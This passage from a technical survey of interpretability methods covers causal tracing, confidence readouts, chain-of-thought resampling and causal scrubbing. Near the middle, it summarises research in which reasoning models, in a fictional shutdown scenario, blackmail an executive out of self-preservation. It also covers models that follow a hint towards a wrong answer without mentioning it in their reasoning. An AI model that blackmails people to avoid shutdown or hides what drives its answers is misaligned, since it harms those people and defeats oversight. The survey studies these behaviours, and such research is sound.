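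They also tested the hypothesis by ablation, setting the output of one attention or MLP layer to zero and measuring the change in accuracy and in the probe's average output. The median R² was 0.33 across 38 combinations of model and dataset, and the prediction beat chance in 36 of them. A further test that removed random subsets of layers also supported the hypothesis. But a median of 0.33 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and R² was −0.78 for Llama 2 13B on one set of web questions. Removing a layer can also stop a model from producing coherent text, so accuracy and confidence may change together for reasons that have little to do with facts.

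### Which questions the tracing covered

The tracing results include only questions for which the correct first token had a clean probability above 0.05. Without a filter like this, many total effects would be too small to divide by. The filter left between 48 and 55 of the 100 questions for each model, so the R² values describe about half of the sample. The excluded half contains the questions the model was least able to answer, where a measure of uncertainty would be most useful.

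Some of the missing cases are confidently wrong answers. When asked what instrument the trumpeter Terence Blanchard plays, the models gave the correct answer very little probability, although the probe's output was high. Teplica and colleagues suggest that the probe may be following the path of the model's wrong first choice. That would fit Cheang and colleagues' finding that wrong answers based on a real association depend on the same states as correct ones. An experimenter could therefore get a better readout for these questions by tracing the probability of whichever answer the model prefers and comparing it with the probe's output, instead of dropping the questions.

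All the tracing was on factual recall, but in an appendix Teplica and colleagues repeated the single-layer ablations on arithmetic problems with two, three and four digits. The prediction beat chance in 11 of 12 cases, but R² ranged from −0.70 to 0.84, so the method works much better for some models and problems than for others. They say only that this suggests models may behave similarly on simple mathematics.

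### What a probe trained on correctness can show

The answer and the probe's output agree partly because they are computed from the same vector. The probe's input is the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt, which the model also uses to compute the first word of its answer. Any restored state that changes the answer must act through that vector, so it will often change the probe's output too.

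Zeroing the subject adds to the problem because it removes everything that might make a question look easy or hard. If a probe responded only to how famous the subject is, its output would change in the corrupted run and recover when the experimenter restored the subject, at much the same sites as the answer. Shuffling the sites rules out a coincidental overlap but not this explanation. It would help to compare the results with those of a probe for something irrelevant, such as whether the subject is a person. If that probe's output recovered at the same sites, the overlap would be poor evidence about confidence in particular.

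A probe can also pick up information that has no effect on the model's behaviour, which is why Hanna and colleagues avoided probes. Teplica and colleagues intervened on states that feed into the probe, which shows what the probe's output depends on but not whether the model uses that information. Testing this would require changing the hidden state along the probe's direction *w* and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

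Steering experiments, which add a fixed vector to a model's hidden states while it runs, come closer to this. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes steering Google's Gemma 3 27B as it chose between answering a question and abstaining. The model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. This is good evidence that the model acts on something represented along the vector's direction. However, the vector came from contrasting questions by how strongly the model preferred its best answer to abstaining, so some effect on abstention was built in.

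### Sentences that state a probability

Even a perfect readout of a system's confidence would not show what the confidence is about. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers argues that researchers need to recover a system's propositional attitudes, which are its attitudes to statements that can be true or false. A system might believe that a war has started, give that statement a probability of 0.5, or have a war as its goal. The same concepts may be active in all three cases, but the system would behave very differently in each.

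Chalmers's ideal is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. He finds causal tracing poorly suited to it because each trace takes many runs of the model and tests one statement that the researcher has chosen in advance. Tracing therefore cannot find a belief that nobody thought to look for. It also deals only with belief or knowledge, not probabilities or goals. Chalmers suggests that researchers could perhaps extend it by tracing outputs that begin "It is 50% likely that ..." or "My goal is that ...".

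That would help with the kinds of attitude, but researchers would still need to choose a statement first. Using another of the readouts above would not remove that need. Entropy, for instance, can show that a model is unsure without showing what it is unsure about.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, ran an experiment very close to Chalmers's suggestion for probabilities. They showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with the answer it had given earlier, and asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each level began with a different token, so the first token was enough to identify the choice. The readout was the logit of the level chosen in the clean run, *y\**, minus the average logit of the other nine:

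$$z_{y^*} - \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k \neq y^*} z_k$$

For the corrupted run, they replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from 100 other questions. Stated confidence dropped to the lowest level. They then restored one state at a time and calculated the share of the lost confidence that came back, as in an ordinary trace. Restoring the layer 25 state at the line break right after the answer recovered 24.3%. Restoring the next token's state recovered nothing (−1.4%).

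The line break comes before the prompt mentions confidence, and a token's hidden state cannot depend on later words, so the model must have evaluated its answer before it was prompted to. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model stores this evaluation at the line break and retrieves it when it has to choose a confidence level. In support of this, they found that moving the line-break state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered stated confidence, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence controlled for the disruption caused by replacing the state at all.

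The result at another token differs sharply from the one in *SCIURus*. Restoring or steering the state just before the answer, which produces the answer's first word, had no effect on stated confidence, yet *SCIURus* reads its probe at that kind of position. The two findings are compatible, because a model may have information about whether it can answer a question and later make a separate judgement of the answer it gave. So a circuit found with a correctness probe need not be the one that produces a statement of confidence.

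Kumaran and colleagues traced only answers with high stated confidence, because corruption could hardly lower confidence that was already near the bottom. Their traces therefore show how the model recovers a judgement of "Almost certain", but are less informative about how it arrives at "Less than even". Restoring a single state also recovered only about a quarter of the effect. The researchers take the line break to be the main route to stated confidence, but not necessarily the only one.

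### A readout for overconfidence

Numerical scales need a measure that covers many possible answers. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), Zhao, He and colleagues asked two 3-billion-parameter models to rate their answers from 0 to 99. They averaged the first-token logits for six high numbers, from 70 to 99, and subtracted the same average for six low numbers, from 0 to 30. Changes in this difference correlated with changes in the stated number, at 0.82 for the Qwen model and 0.73 for the Llama model.

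To isolate overconfidence, they took questions that a model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with the correct one. They kept the cases in which this swap lowered the model's confidence, and searched for the components responsible. Keeping 3,000 connections between components, less than 0.6% of the total, preserved at least 70% of the effect. Removing those connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the readout's original value.

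Steering ten of the components also brought stated confidence closer to accuracy. For the Qwen model on one dataset, the expected calibration error, which measures the average gap between the two, fell from 0.492 to 0.111. This is a practical improvement, but a low calibration error does not mean that a model's confidence is higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones. A model whose stated confidence always equaled its average accuracy would also have a low error. Zhao and colleagues also used the same readout to choose their cases and to find the components, so their circuit explains one kind of overconfidence rather than stated confidence in general.

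A fixed scale also limits how much a rating can change. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes steering applied to models that rate their confidence from 0 to 9. A rating that starts near 9 has almost no room to rise, so steering towards higher confidence looks weaker than it is. Averaging over all answers hid this, and the researchers saw it only when they sorted the answers by initial rating.

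### Whether stated confidence is the model's own probability

All these experiments trace what a model reports. Chalmers wanted the probability it actually assigns, and there is growing evidence that the two differ.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states. Both worked fairly well, but in Qwen2.5-7B their weight vectors were almost at right angles in every layer, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction. On mathematics problems, steering Llama 3.1 8B along a stated-confidence direction moved its average stated confidence from 45% to anywhere between 18% and 86%.

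Two probes with perpendicular weights can still give correlated outputs, because the hidden states they read vary more in some directions than in others. Miao and Ungar got a different result when they compared average hidden states instead of probe weights. The two directions then had a similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. The steering result matters more for causal tracing because it shows that an intervention can greatly change the model's reported confidence without giving it any new evidence about the answer.

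Behavioural evidence also supports this. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, state their confidence, and later decide whether to show that answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Across four models and two datasets, stated confidence usually predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The probabilities of the answer options, adjusted to match accuracy on other questions, mostly predicted both about equally well, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

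If a model answers only when its stated confidence passes a cut-off, part of this gap could appear even if that confidence measured only likely correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision, but it predicted correctness hardly better than chance. This suggests that tracing a sentence such as "It is 50% likely that ..." will find states that control how readily the model stands by its answer, and that these only partly overlap with the states that carry its evidence for the answer.

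Chalmers also suggests tracing sentences about goals, but this faces the same difficulty and the results are harder to check. Researchers can compare a stated probability with how often the model is right, and all the studies above depend on some version of that comparison. To check a sentence beginning "My goal is that ...", they would first need independent evidence of the model's goals.

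## Reasoning that unfolds over many sampled words

Most of the readouts described so far measure a model's output at a single point. Many models now write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps in ordinary text, before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model whose responses to hard mathematics problems averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. The first token after the question might begin a remark like "Let me think", and its probability is almost no help in predicting whether the model will reach the right answer.

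### The outcome is a success rate

A model usually samples each token at random according to the predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different chains of thought and different conclusions. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For such a problem, the model produces a distribution over answers rather than a single answer.

A restored state can affect this distribution in two ways. Later tokens can attend to the restored state directly. The state can also change which word the model samples next, and that word is then part of the input at every later step. A small change in one word's probability may lead to a different line of reasoning, or it may make no difference because the model later corrects a mistake. Measuring the next token's probability does not show which of these will happen.

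The natural replacement is the success rate *R*, the share of sampled continuations that end in the right answer:

$$\text{indirect effect} = R_{\text{restored}} - R_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Success rates are expensive to measure. To estimate a rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, an experimenter needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 384.2$$

or 385 continuations for each intervention. The indirect effect is a difference between two such estimates, so its margin of error is about 7 points.

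The model that Bogdan and colleagues used has 48 layers, so an average response contains about 202,000 hidden states. Restoring each state separately, with 385 continuations per state, would take about 78 million continuations, many of them thousands of tokens long. By comparison, tracing a seven-token prompt through GPT-2 XL with ten noise draws takes 3,360 restored runs, each ending after one prediction.

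### Cheaper ways to score a whole answer

Greedy decoding avoids sampling by always taking the model's most probable token, so each intervention needs only one continuation. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used it on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They had a model solve each problem step by step, then copied one hidden state from that chain of thought into the end of a prompt that asked for only the answer. LLaMA 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with a chain of thought and 8.7% without one.

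For 99.5% of the problems, at least one copied state led to the right answer, but a chain of 150 tokens tested at 16 layers allows 2,400 attempts. Individual patches succeeded between 18% and 33% of the time, depending on the layer. When the team replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of those patches still gave the right answer.

The text that followed a patch also matters. When the model wrote out a full chain of reasoning, it was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it gave only a final answer. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the copied states contain information that helps solve the problem. But some patches may succeed only because they get the model to reason step by step again, and it then reaches the answer through the new text.

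Greedy decoding also follows only one path, which may not be typical of the sampled ones. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) regenerated the whole response greedily after each patch, used an automatic checker to test whether it followed a particular instruction, and found that no range of layers stood out.

Another way to save effort is to test fewer interventions. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) swapped an eight-dimensional part of the hidden states between a model trained by reinforcement learning and the original model throughout generation. Putting the trained model's part into the original transferred 50% of the accuracy gain on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The researchers had fixed the layers and the number of dimensions before seeing any AIME results, so they could not pick the best of many attempts.

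In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) kept the generated chain fixed and scored only the first token of the final answer. They copied attention-head outputs from every token of the chain into a run that answered directly. Even with a model of half a billion parameters, this took about 30 seconds per token, so a chain of 4,208 tokens would take 35 hours. Copying a set of heads together had a meaningful effect, but copying one head at a time did not. Holding the chain fixed makes the experiment manageable but leaves out how the model came to write that chain.

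### Tracing short, controlled reasoning tasks

Researchers can make ordinary tracing practical again by designing the task around it. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on an invented set of facts about 1,000 entities. The tasks were to compare entities by an attribute such as height, to sort them, and to follow a chain of relations, for instance from a person to an employer to a city. Every entity and value was a single token. For each task, they trained one model to give only the answer and another to write the intermediate steps first.

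They traced these models as follows:

1. Run the original query and record the log-probability of the right answer.
2. Replace one token in the query, run the model again and save its hidden states.
3. Return to the original query and insert one hidden state from the altered run.
4. Record how far the log-probability of the right answer falls.

This reverses the original method, so it finds states that the model needs in order to keep its answer. In the answer-only models, the important states for comparing and sorting were in roughly the first seven layers. In the models that wrote out their steps, no clear pattern appeared for either task. For chains of relations, the answer-only model failed completely on new entities. The model that wrote out its steps had a clear serial pattern in the middle and upper layers.

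Pengmei and colleagues take the missing pattern as a sign that the computation is more distributed. The choice of corruption could also contribute. If changing an entity in the query leaves the written values as they were, the states at those values may hardly differ between the two runs, so the trace would miss them.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, removed the sampled words altogether. They studied CODI, a training method that teaches a model to produce a fixed number of vectors, called latent thoughts, in place of written reasoning. Their main model had three layers and produced six latent thoughts. It had to compute a sequence in which each state *s* depends on the previous one and a new input *x*:

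$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

With inputs 3, 8 and 7, the intermediate state is 3 × 8 + 1 = 25. The next step gives 25 × 7 + 1 = 176, and the answer is the remainder after division by 50, which is 26. Liang and Pan corrupted an input by doubling it. Changing 8 to 16 makes the intermediate state 49 and the answer 44. They then restored one clean state at a time and measured the share of lost accuracy that returned, using only examples the model had originally solved.

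When the second input was corrupted, restoring the state at the position before the first latent thought brought back up to 100% of the accuracy. Restoring the first latent thought brought back around 80% and restoring the second around 70%, while restoring later ones had no effect. When the third input was corrupted, restoring latent thoughts didn't help, but restoring the state at the answer position brought back all of the accuracy. The model apparently computes the intermediate state early in its latent thoughts and brings in the third input by a separate route.

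Liang and Pan checked this by swapping latent thoughts between problems that had the same last input but different intermediate states. Swapping the first latent thought gave the other problem's answer in 80.1% of cases, while swapping the fifth did so in 0.5%. Yet a probe could read the intermediate state from all six latent thoughts, including those that hardly affected the answer when swapped.

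These tasks can be traced because the researchers know the correct intermediate values, the answer is one token, and corresponding steps occupy the same positions in every run. Few interventions are possible, too, and Liang and Pan needed only 48 for each corrupted example with three inputs. An ordinary chain of thought rarely has any of these features, since changing the input can change the number of steps as well as their content.

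The clear results also depended on the problem. With four or more updates, usually only the last one or two intermediate states were readable. When Liang and Pan replaced 50 with a prime number such as 41, accuracy dropped and even those states became unreadable. Their explanation is that some updates modulo 50 discard information. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible results, so the model can often ignore much of the earlier sequence. Every update modulo a prime keeps different earlier states distinct, so the model has to track the whole history.

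### Patching between two runs of the same prompt

Sampling also lets an experimenter patch between runs of the same prompt when some runs give a correct answer and others a false one. Akarlar (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, which uses "hallucination" to mean a fluent but false continuation. For example, the model continued "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with either Naypyidaw, which is correct, or Yangon.

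Akarlar sampled 20 continuations for each of 61 prompts. For 27 prompts, at least two continuations were correct and at least two were hallucinated. Runs from the same prompt necessarily had identical internal states before the first sampled token, and they usually diverged right after it. Akarlar then took eight of these 27 prompts and replaced one hidden state at the first sampled token with the state from a run that had the opposite outcome. Each condition had three trials per prompt, or 24 in total, except for two controls with 48.

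| Intervention | Outcome counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct state into a hallucinated run, best layer | Correct | 33.3% |
| Correct state from a different prompt | Correct | 12.5% |
| State from another hallucinated run of the same prompt | Correct | 12.5% |
| No patch, sample again | Correct | 10.4% |
| Hallucinated state into a correct run, best layer | Hallucinated | 87.5% |

Averaged over all 28 layers, attempts to corrupt a correct run succeeded 68.5% of the time, while attempts to correct a hallucinated run succeeded 16.0% of the time. Patching four consecutive steps at layer 20 raised the correction rate from 12.5% to 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that hallucination resembles a basin that a model enters easily and leaves with difficulty.

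The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. The correction rate of 33.3% was the best result among 28 layers, and with 24 trials its 95% confidence interval is 18% to 53%. The corruption rate at layer 20 was 87.5% in one set of trials but between 58% and 67% in another set that varied the generation step.

The controls covered only correction. Akarlar compares the corruption rate with the 10.4% of fresh samples that were correct, but the share that hallucinated, which could be close to 90%, would be a better comparison. A patch that merely disrupted a correct run, in effect making the model start again, might therefore produce a hallucination most of the time. The asymmetry could reflect how rarely the model answers these prompts correctly. Patching in a hallucinated state from a different prompt would help to test whether disruption alone explains the asymmetry.

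### Resampling whole sentences

Bogdan and colleagues took a different approach and intervened on the text. They used ten problems, with one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. To measure the importance of a sentence *S*, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a replacement *T*. They discarded continuations in which *T* meant much the same as *S*, as judged by a model that compares sentence meanings, and compared the final answers *A*:

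$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A \mid T \text{ differs from } S) \;\|\; p(A \mid S)\,\right]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, here applied to final answers instead of next tokens. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered earlier work had more influence than sentences that did calculations.

An older method gave the opposite ranking. It interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an immediate answer, which makes calculations look most important. But a calculation may follow almost inevitably from an earlier plan. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed converting the number to decimal first, in its thirteenth sentence. Accuracy under resampling rose sharply at that sentence. Forced answering did not show this rise, because the model had not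 yet done the conversion.

Even after resampling removes a sentence, a model may write the same idea again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the text. They called the number of attempts the sentence's resilience, and measured importance using only continuations in which the idea never returned.

They applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI system learns that it is about to be shut down and can blackmail the executive responsible. Across four reasoning models, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts. These sentences had a tiny effect on the final decision, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, while sentences planning the blackmail had a larger effect. One weakness of this measure is that it selects continuations by what happens later,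 and chains that never return to an idea may differ in other ways that affect the decision.

Macar and colleagues also compared resampled sentences with sentences written by hand or taken from other chains. Inserting handwritten or transplanted sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns usually had little effect on blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point had larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. An experimenter who used only handwritten edits could wrongly conclude that the reasoning text hardly matters.

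Macar and colleagues ran an experiment similar to activation patching, but moved text between runs instead of activations. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose 40 chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first sentence, the first two sentences and so on into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations each time. The hinted answer generally became more common as they copied more sentences, with no single decisive step, so the hint had influenced the reasoning throughout.

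### What text interventions gain and lose

In resampling, the model writes the replacement sentence itself, so its internal states come from text it could plausibly have produced, which patching does not guarantee. The original and replacement sentences follow the same text, so chance determines which one appears, much as in a randomised experiment. Resampling also needs no access to the model's internals, and it directly measures effects on the final answer or decision.

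Resampling does not identify which layers or attention heads produce the effect. It also cannot isolate a consideration that affects the model without appearing in a particular sentence. Macar and colleagues therefore do not treat their result as definitive evidence that self-preservation plays no part in the blackmail decision.

To look for a connection to the model's internals, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured the effect on later ones. The results agreed in direction with resampling for 19 of 20 chains, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20. The correlation may be low partly because blocking attention measures direct effects, while resampling also includes effects that pass through other sentences.

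Resampling still takes a lot of computation. With 100 continuations per sentence, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and a chain of 144 sentences needs about 14,400 continuations. But resampling can narrow the search for internal states. Once it identifies an important sentence, an experimenter could trace only that sentence's last token. At 385 continuations for each of 48 layers, that would take about 18,500 continuations instead of 78 million.

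## Features that occur together in the data

Noise removes all of a subject's properties at once, so a trace can show that a state matters without showing which property makes it matter. If restoring one state for the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in" brings back "Sweden", that state may carry a stored fact about Lindgren or only the information that her name looks Swedish. The recovered probability can be the same in both cases.

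### Choosing what to change

Replacing the prompt instead of adding noise lets an experimenter choose which properties change. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Each replacement below isolates a different property.

| Names in the replacement | Expected answer | What differs from the original |
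|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob ... Alice | Bob | The names themselves |
| John and Mary ... Mary | John | The answer's name and its position |
| Mary and John ... Mary | John | The answer's name, but not its position |
| John and Mary ... Alice | None | Whether any name occurs twice |

Replacing "John and Mary ... John" with "John and Mary ... Mary" changes both the answer, from Mary to John, and its position, from the second name in the sentence to the first. A state that restores the original answer could therefore represent either the name or its position. Using "Mary and John ... Mary" instead also makes the answer John but keeps it in second place. A state that represents only the position is then the same in both runs, so restoring it cannot have an effect.

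An experiment that makes a narrow change to a prompt misses components that respond to what stays the same. Replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a prompt about which country each leads will not reveal a component that recognises political leaders, or one that prepares the model to name a country. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend narrow changes for exploring and a wide range of prompts for confirming a hypothesis. Even replacing Merkel with Biden changes more than the country, because the two also differ in sex, native language and the form of their names.

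### Noise compared with prompt swaps

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, directly compared the two kinds of corruption, noise and swapped prompts. Researchers were using both at the time, with no agreed reason to prefer either. For factual recall, they built 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and restored five of GPT-2 XL's MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. Noise gave the familiar peak at around layer 16, but the peak was barely noticeable with swapped prompts. The peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped prompts, depending on how many layers they restored together.

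Part of the gap between noise and swaps may arise because a swap preserves the features that both subjects share. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous European landmarks, so when one replaces the other, restoring a state that carries only that information has no effect. Zhang and Nanda also suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing by putting it in a condition that never occurred in training.

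Their evidence for this comes from GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Certain attention heads, called name movers, copy the answer from earlier in the sentence. On clean prompts, an average of 0.58 of their attention went to the right name. When the second "John" was swapped for "Mary", they behaved normally and attended to the other name. When noise covered the second "John", their attention was split, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring a group of earlier heads that steer the name movers recovered the whole effect after a swap but only about half of it after noise.

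Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they do not say that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swaps gave sharper peaks than noise did. The choice of words to corrupt also affected which name movers were found. Corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three, while corrupting the two names in the first clause revealed all three with almost every technique.

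### How causal scrubbing works

Patching can show that a state responds to a particular change of prompt. Researchers usually want to claim more, for instance that a certain attention head counts brackets. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., Redwood Research, 2022) turns such a claim into a test. If the head carries only the count, replacing its output with the one it produces on any other input with the same count should not change the model's performance.

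One example is a model that receives three numbers and has to output whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3.

1. **Hypothesis.** The researcher writes down a small diagram of calculations. One step checks the first number, another checks the second, and a last step combines the results with "or". The third number plays no part.
2. **Correspondence.** The researcher matches each calculation to a part of the model. Any part without a match counts as unimportant.
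3. **Equivalence classes.** For each calculation, the inputs in the dataset fall into groups that give the same result. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) belong together for the first check, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. For the second check they belong to different groups.
4. **Recursive swaps.** Starting from the output and a random reference input, the algorithm chooses a random donor input from the same group for each part that feeds the output. It then does the same for the parts that feed those parts, and so on back to the input. Unimportant parts receive states from any input at all.
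5. **Performance recovered.** After many such runs, the researcher compares the average loss (a penalty for wrong or unconfident answers) with two reference points.

Writing *L* for the loss, the score is

$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

where the shuffled loss is what the model gets when someone pairs its outputs with the labels at random. A score of 100% means that all the swaps together did no harm. Causal tracing restores a state and looks for an improvement, whereas causal scrubbing makes every replacement that the hypothesis permits and looks for damage.

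The team tried this on a small transformer that decides with 99.99% accuracy whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. Their hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. This recovered 93% of the performance. Adding a claim about how the two counting heads get their information lowered the score to 88%, and adding a claim about how the third head works lowered it to 84%. With both additions, the score was 72%, and a single run could combine states from 51 different inputs.

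A score like 72% is hard to interpret. The shuffled loss here was 4.30, so 72% corresponds to a loss of about 1.2. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, and a model that ignored its input and always gave that probability would have a loss of about 0.57, so the scrubbed model did worse than a constant guess. The team acknowledged this in a comment, adding that the scrubbed model was still very confident when it was wrong, and that rescaling its confidence would probably bring its loss well below that of the constant guess.

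The score was more useful for comparing hypotheses. When the team studied how a two-layer model continues repeated text, the standard account of the mechanism scored only 35%, and a series of refinements raised this to 86%. Even so, one of the method's developers later wrote of such scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and proposed judging an explanation by how useful it is for another task, such as finding inputs that fool the model.

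### Why correlated features pass the test

Causal scrubbing uses a hypothesis only to sort the dataset into groups. If two features have matching values on every input, hypotheses based on them sort the dataset identically, permit the same swaps and get the same score, however many times the test is repeated. In a dataset where everyone with a Swedish-looking name was born in Sweden, and nobody else was, the test can't distinguish between the two hypotheses about Lindgren's name.

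Redwood Research lists this among the method's limitations and adds that features need not match perfectly for the problem to arise. Suppose that features A and B are each present in half of the inputs and agree on 98% of them. A component of the model detects A, the model's answer depends only on that component, and a researcher mistakenly labels it a detector of B. The test then replaces its state with the state from a random input that has the same value of B. The true feature, A, changes in two cases: the original input is one where A and B agree and the donor is one where they disagree, or the reverse. The probability is

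$$0.98 \times 0.02 + 0.02 \times 0.98 = 2 \times 0.98 \times 0.02 = 0.0392$$

The swaps change the feature that matters only 3.9% of the time, compared with 50% if A and B were independent.

If the model's task is to report A, its accuracy falls from 100% to 96.1%. Shuffling the answers would give 50%, so the wrong label recovers (96.1 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 92% of the performance. In general, when the two features agree on a share *a* of the inputs, the wrong label recovers

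$$1 - \frac{2a(1-a)}{0.5} = (2a - 1)^2$$

The score is the square of the correlation between the features. It is 64% when the features match 90% of the time and 98% when they match 99.5% of the time.

The correct label would have scored 100% in this example, so a researcher who tried both would see the difference. But real hypotheses fall short for many reasons at once, and a researcher who gets 92% has little reason to suspect the label. With the bracket checker, the team first tested a simpler hypothesis, in which the two counting heads checked only for equal numbers of brackets and ignored how the string began, and it scored 88%. Adding the opening bracket to the hypothesis raised the score to 93%, but the team noted that they could not have inferred from the 88% that something was missing. They knew to look because they had already studied those heads by other means.

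The average also hides where the damage falls:

| Inputs | Share of the data | How often a swap changes A |
|---|---|---|
| A and B agree | 98% | 2% |
| A and B disagree | 2% | 98% |
| All | 100% | 3.9% |

Half of all the errors come from the 2% of inputs where A and B disagree. The scrubbed model is almost always wrong on those inputs, which is obvious when they are examined separately. A researcher can do this only if the dataset contains some of these inputs and they have thought of A as an alternative to B.

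### Wrong hypotheses with perfect scores

A hypothesis can also get a perfect score when it names a feature uncorrelated with the true one. Scheurer and colleagues demonstrated this in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* by building small programs whose workings they knew exactly. They began with a case in which the method does well, a program that added four digits in pairs, and tested all 24 possible orders of addition as hypotheses. The correct order and its equivalents had a scrubbed loss of 0, and the loss grew as the order became more wrong.

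The failures came from programs that made mistakes. One program was supposed to output 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, but it returned the first bit, so it was right half of the time. The false hypothesis was that it returned the second bit. Under that hypothesis, the test may change the first bit freely, which turns some right answers into wrong ones and an equal number of wrong answers into right ones. The average loss therefore stays at 0.5, and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

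A second program was less artificial. It added up a list of numbers but always came out 2 too high. The last number in each list was either 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis was that the program ignored it. When the test swaps a 1 for a −1, the program's total drops by 2 and happens to be correct. The reverse swap raises the error to 4, and in the other half of cases nothing changes:

$$0.25 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$$

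The average error is exactly the same as before. Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation. It can happen only when the model makes errors that can be corrected, so they advise caution when applying the method to models that perform poorly on the task.

A hypothesis can also be true but too vague. "This part of the model sorts a list" gets a perfect score whichever sorting algorithm the model uses. When there is an obvious algorithm for the job, readers may mistake the high score for confirmation that the model uses it, though the test itself is not in error. Two algorithms that agree on every list in the dataset may behave differently on lists outside it.

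Discussion of the post produced several fixes for cancellation. The simplest is to measure the size of the change in loss on each example before averaging. In the two-bit program, half of the swaps change the loss by 1, so the average change is 0.5 instead of 0. In the adding program, the average change is 1. Scheurer and colleagues recommended looking at individual examples and said that researchers at Redwood had started to do so.

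Another commenter wanted to drop the labels and compare the scrubbed model's outputs with the original model's outputs. A reply defended the average loss, arguing that models contain random interference and that an explanation of why a model usually succeeds should not have to reproduce every accidental error. The commenter answered that what looks like an accident on one set of inputs may determine how the model behaves on another, so an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete. That seems right if the aim is to predict behaviour on new inputs, where two correlated features may no longer occur together.

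One of the method's developers proposed letting an adversary choose the swaps, so that the test uses the permitted set of replacements that makes a hypothesis look worst instead of averaging over all of them. This would catch both faulty examples, as Scheurer and colleagues agreed, though they expected a worst-case result to be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is. It would also catch the mislabelled detector in the 98% example, because the adversary could pick donors on which A and B disagree. If the features are perfectly correlated, no such donors exist, so the adversarial test would miss the error, as averaging does.

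### Whether the evidence can single out one explanation

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that problems of this kind occur throughout the field. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found "activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures because they had not corrected for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues similarly trained a probe on the internal states of a language model with random weights, and the probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance.

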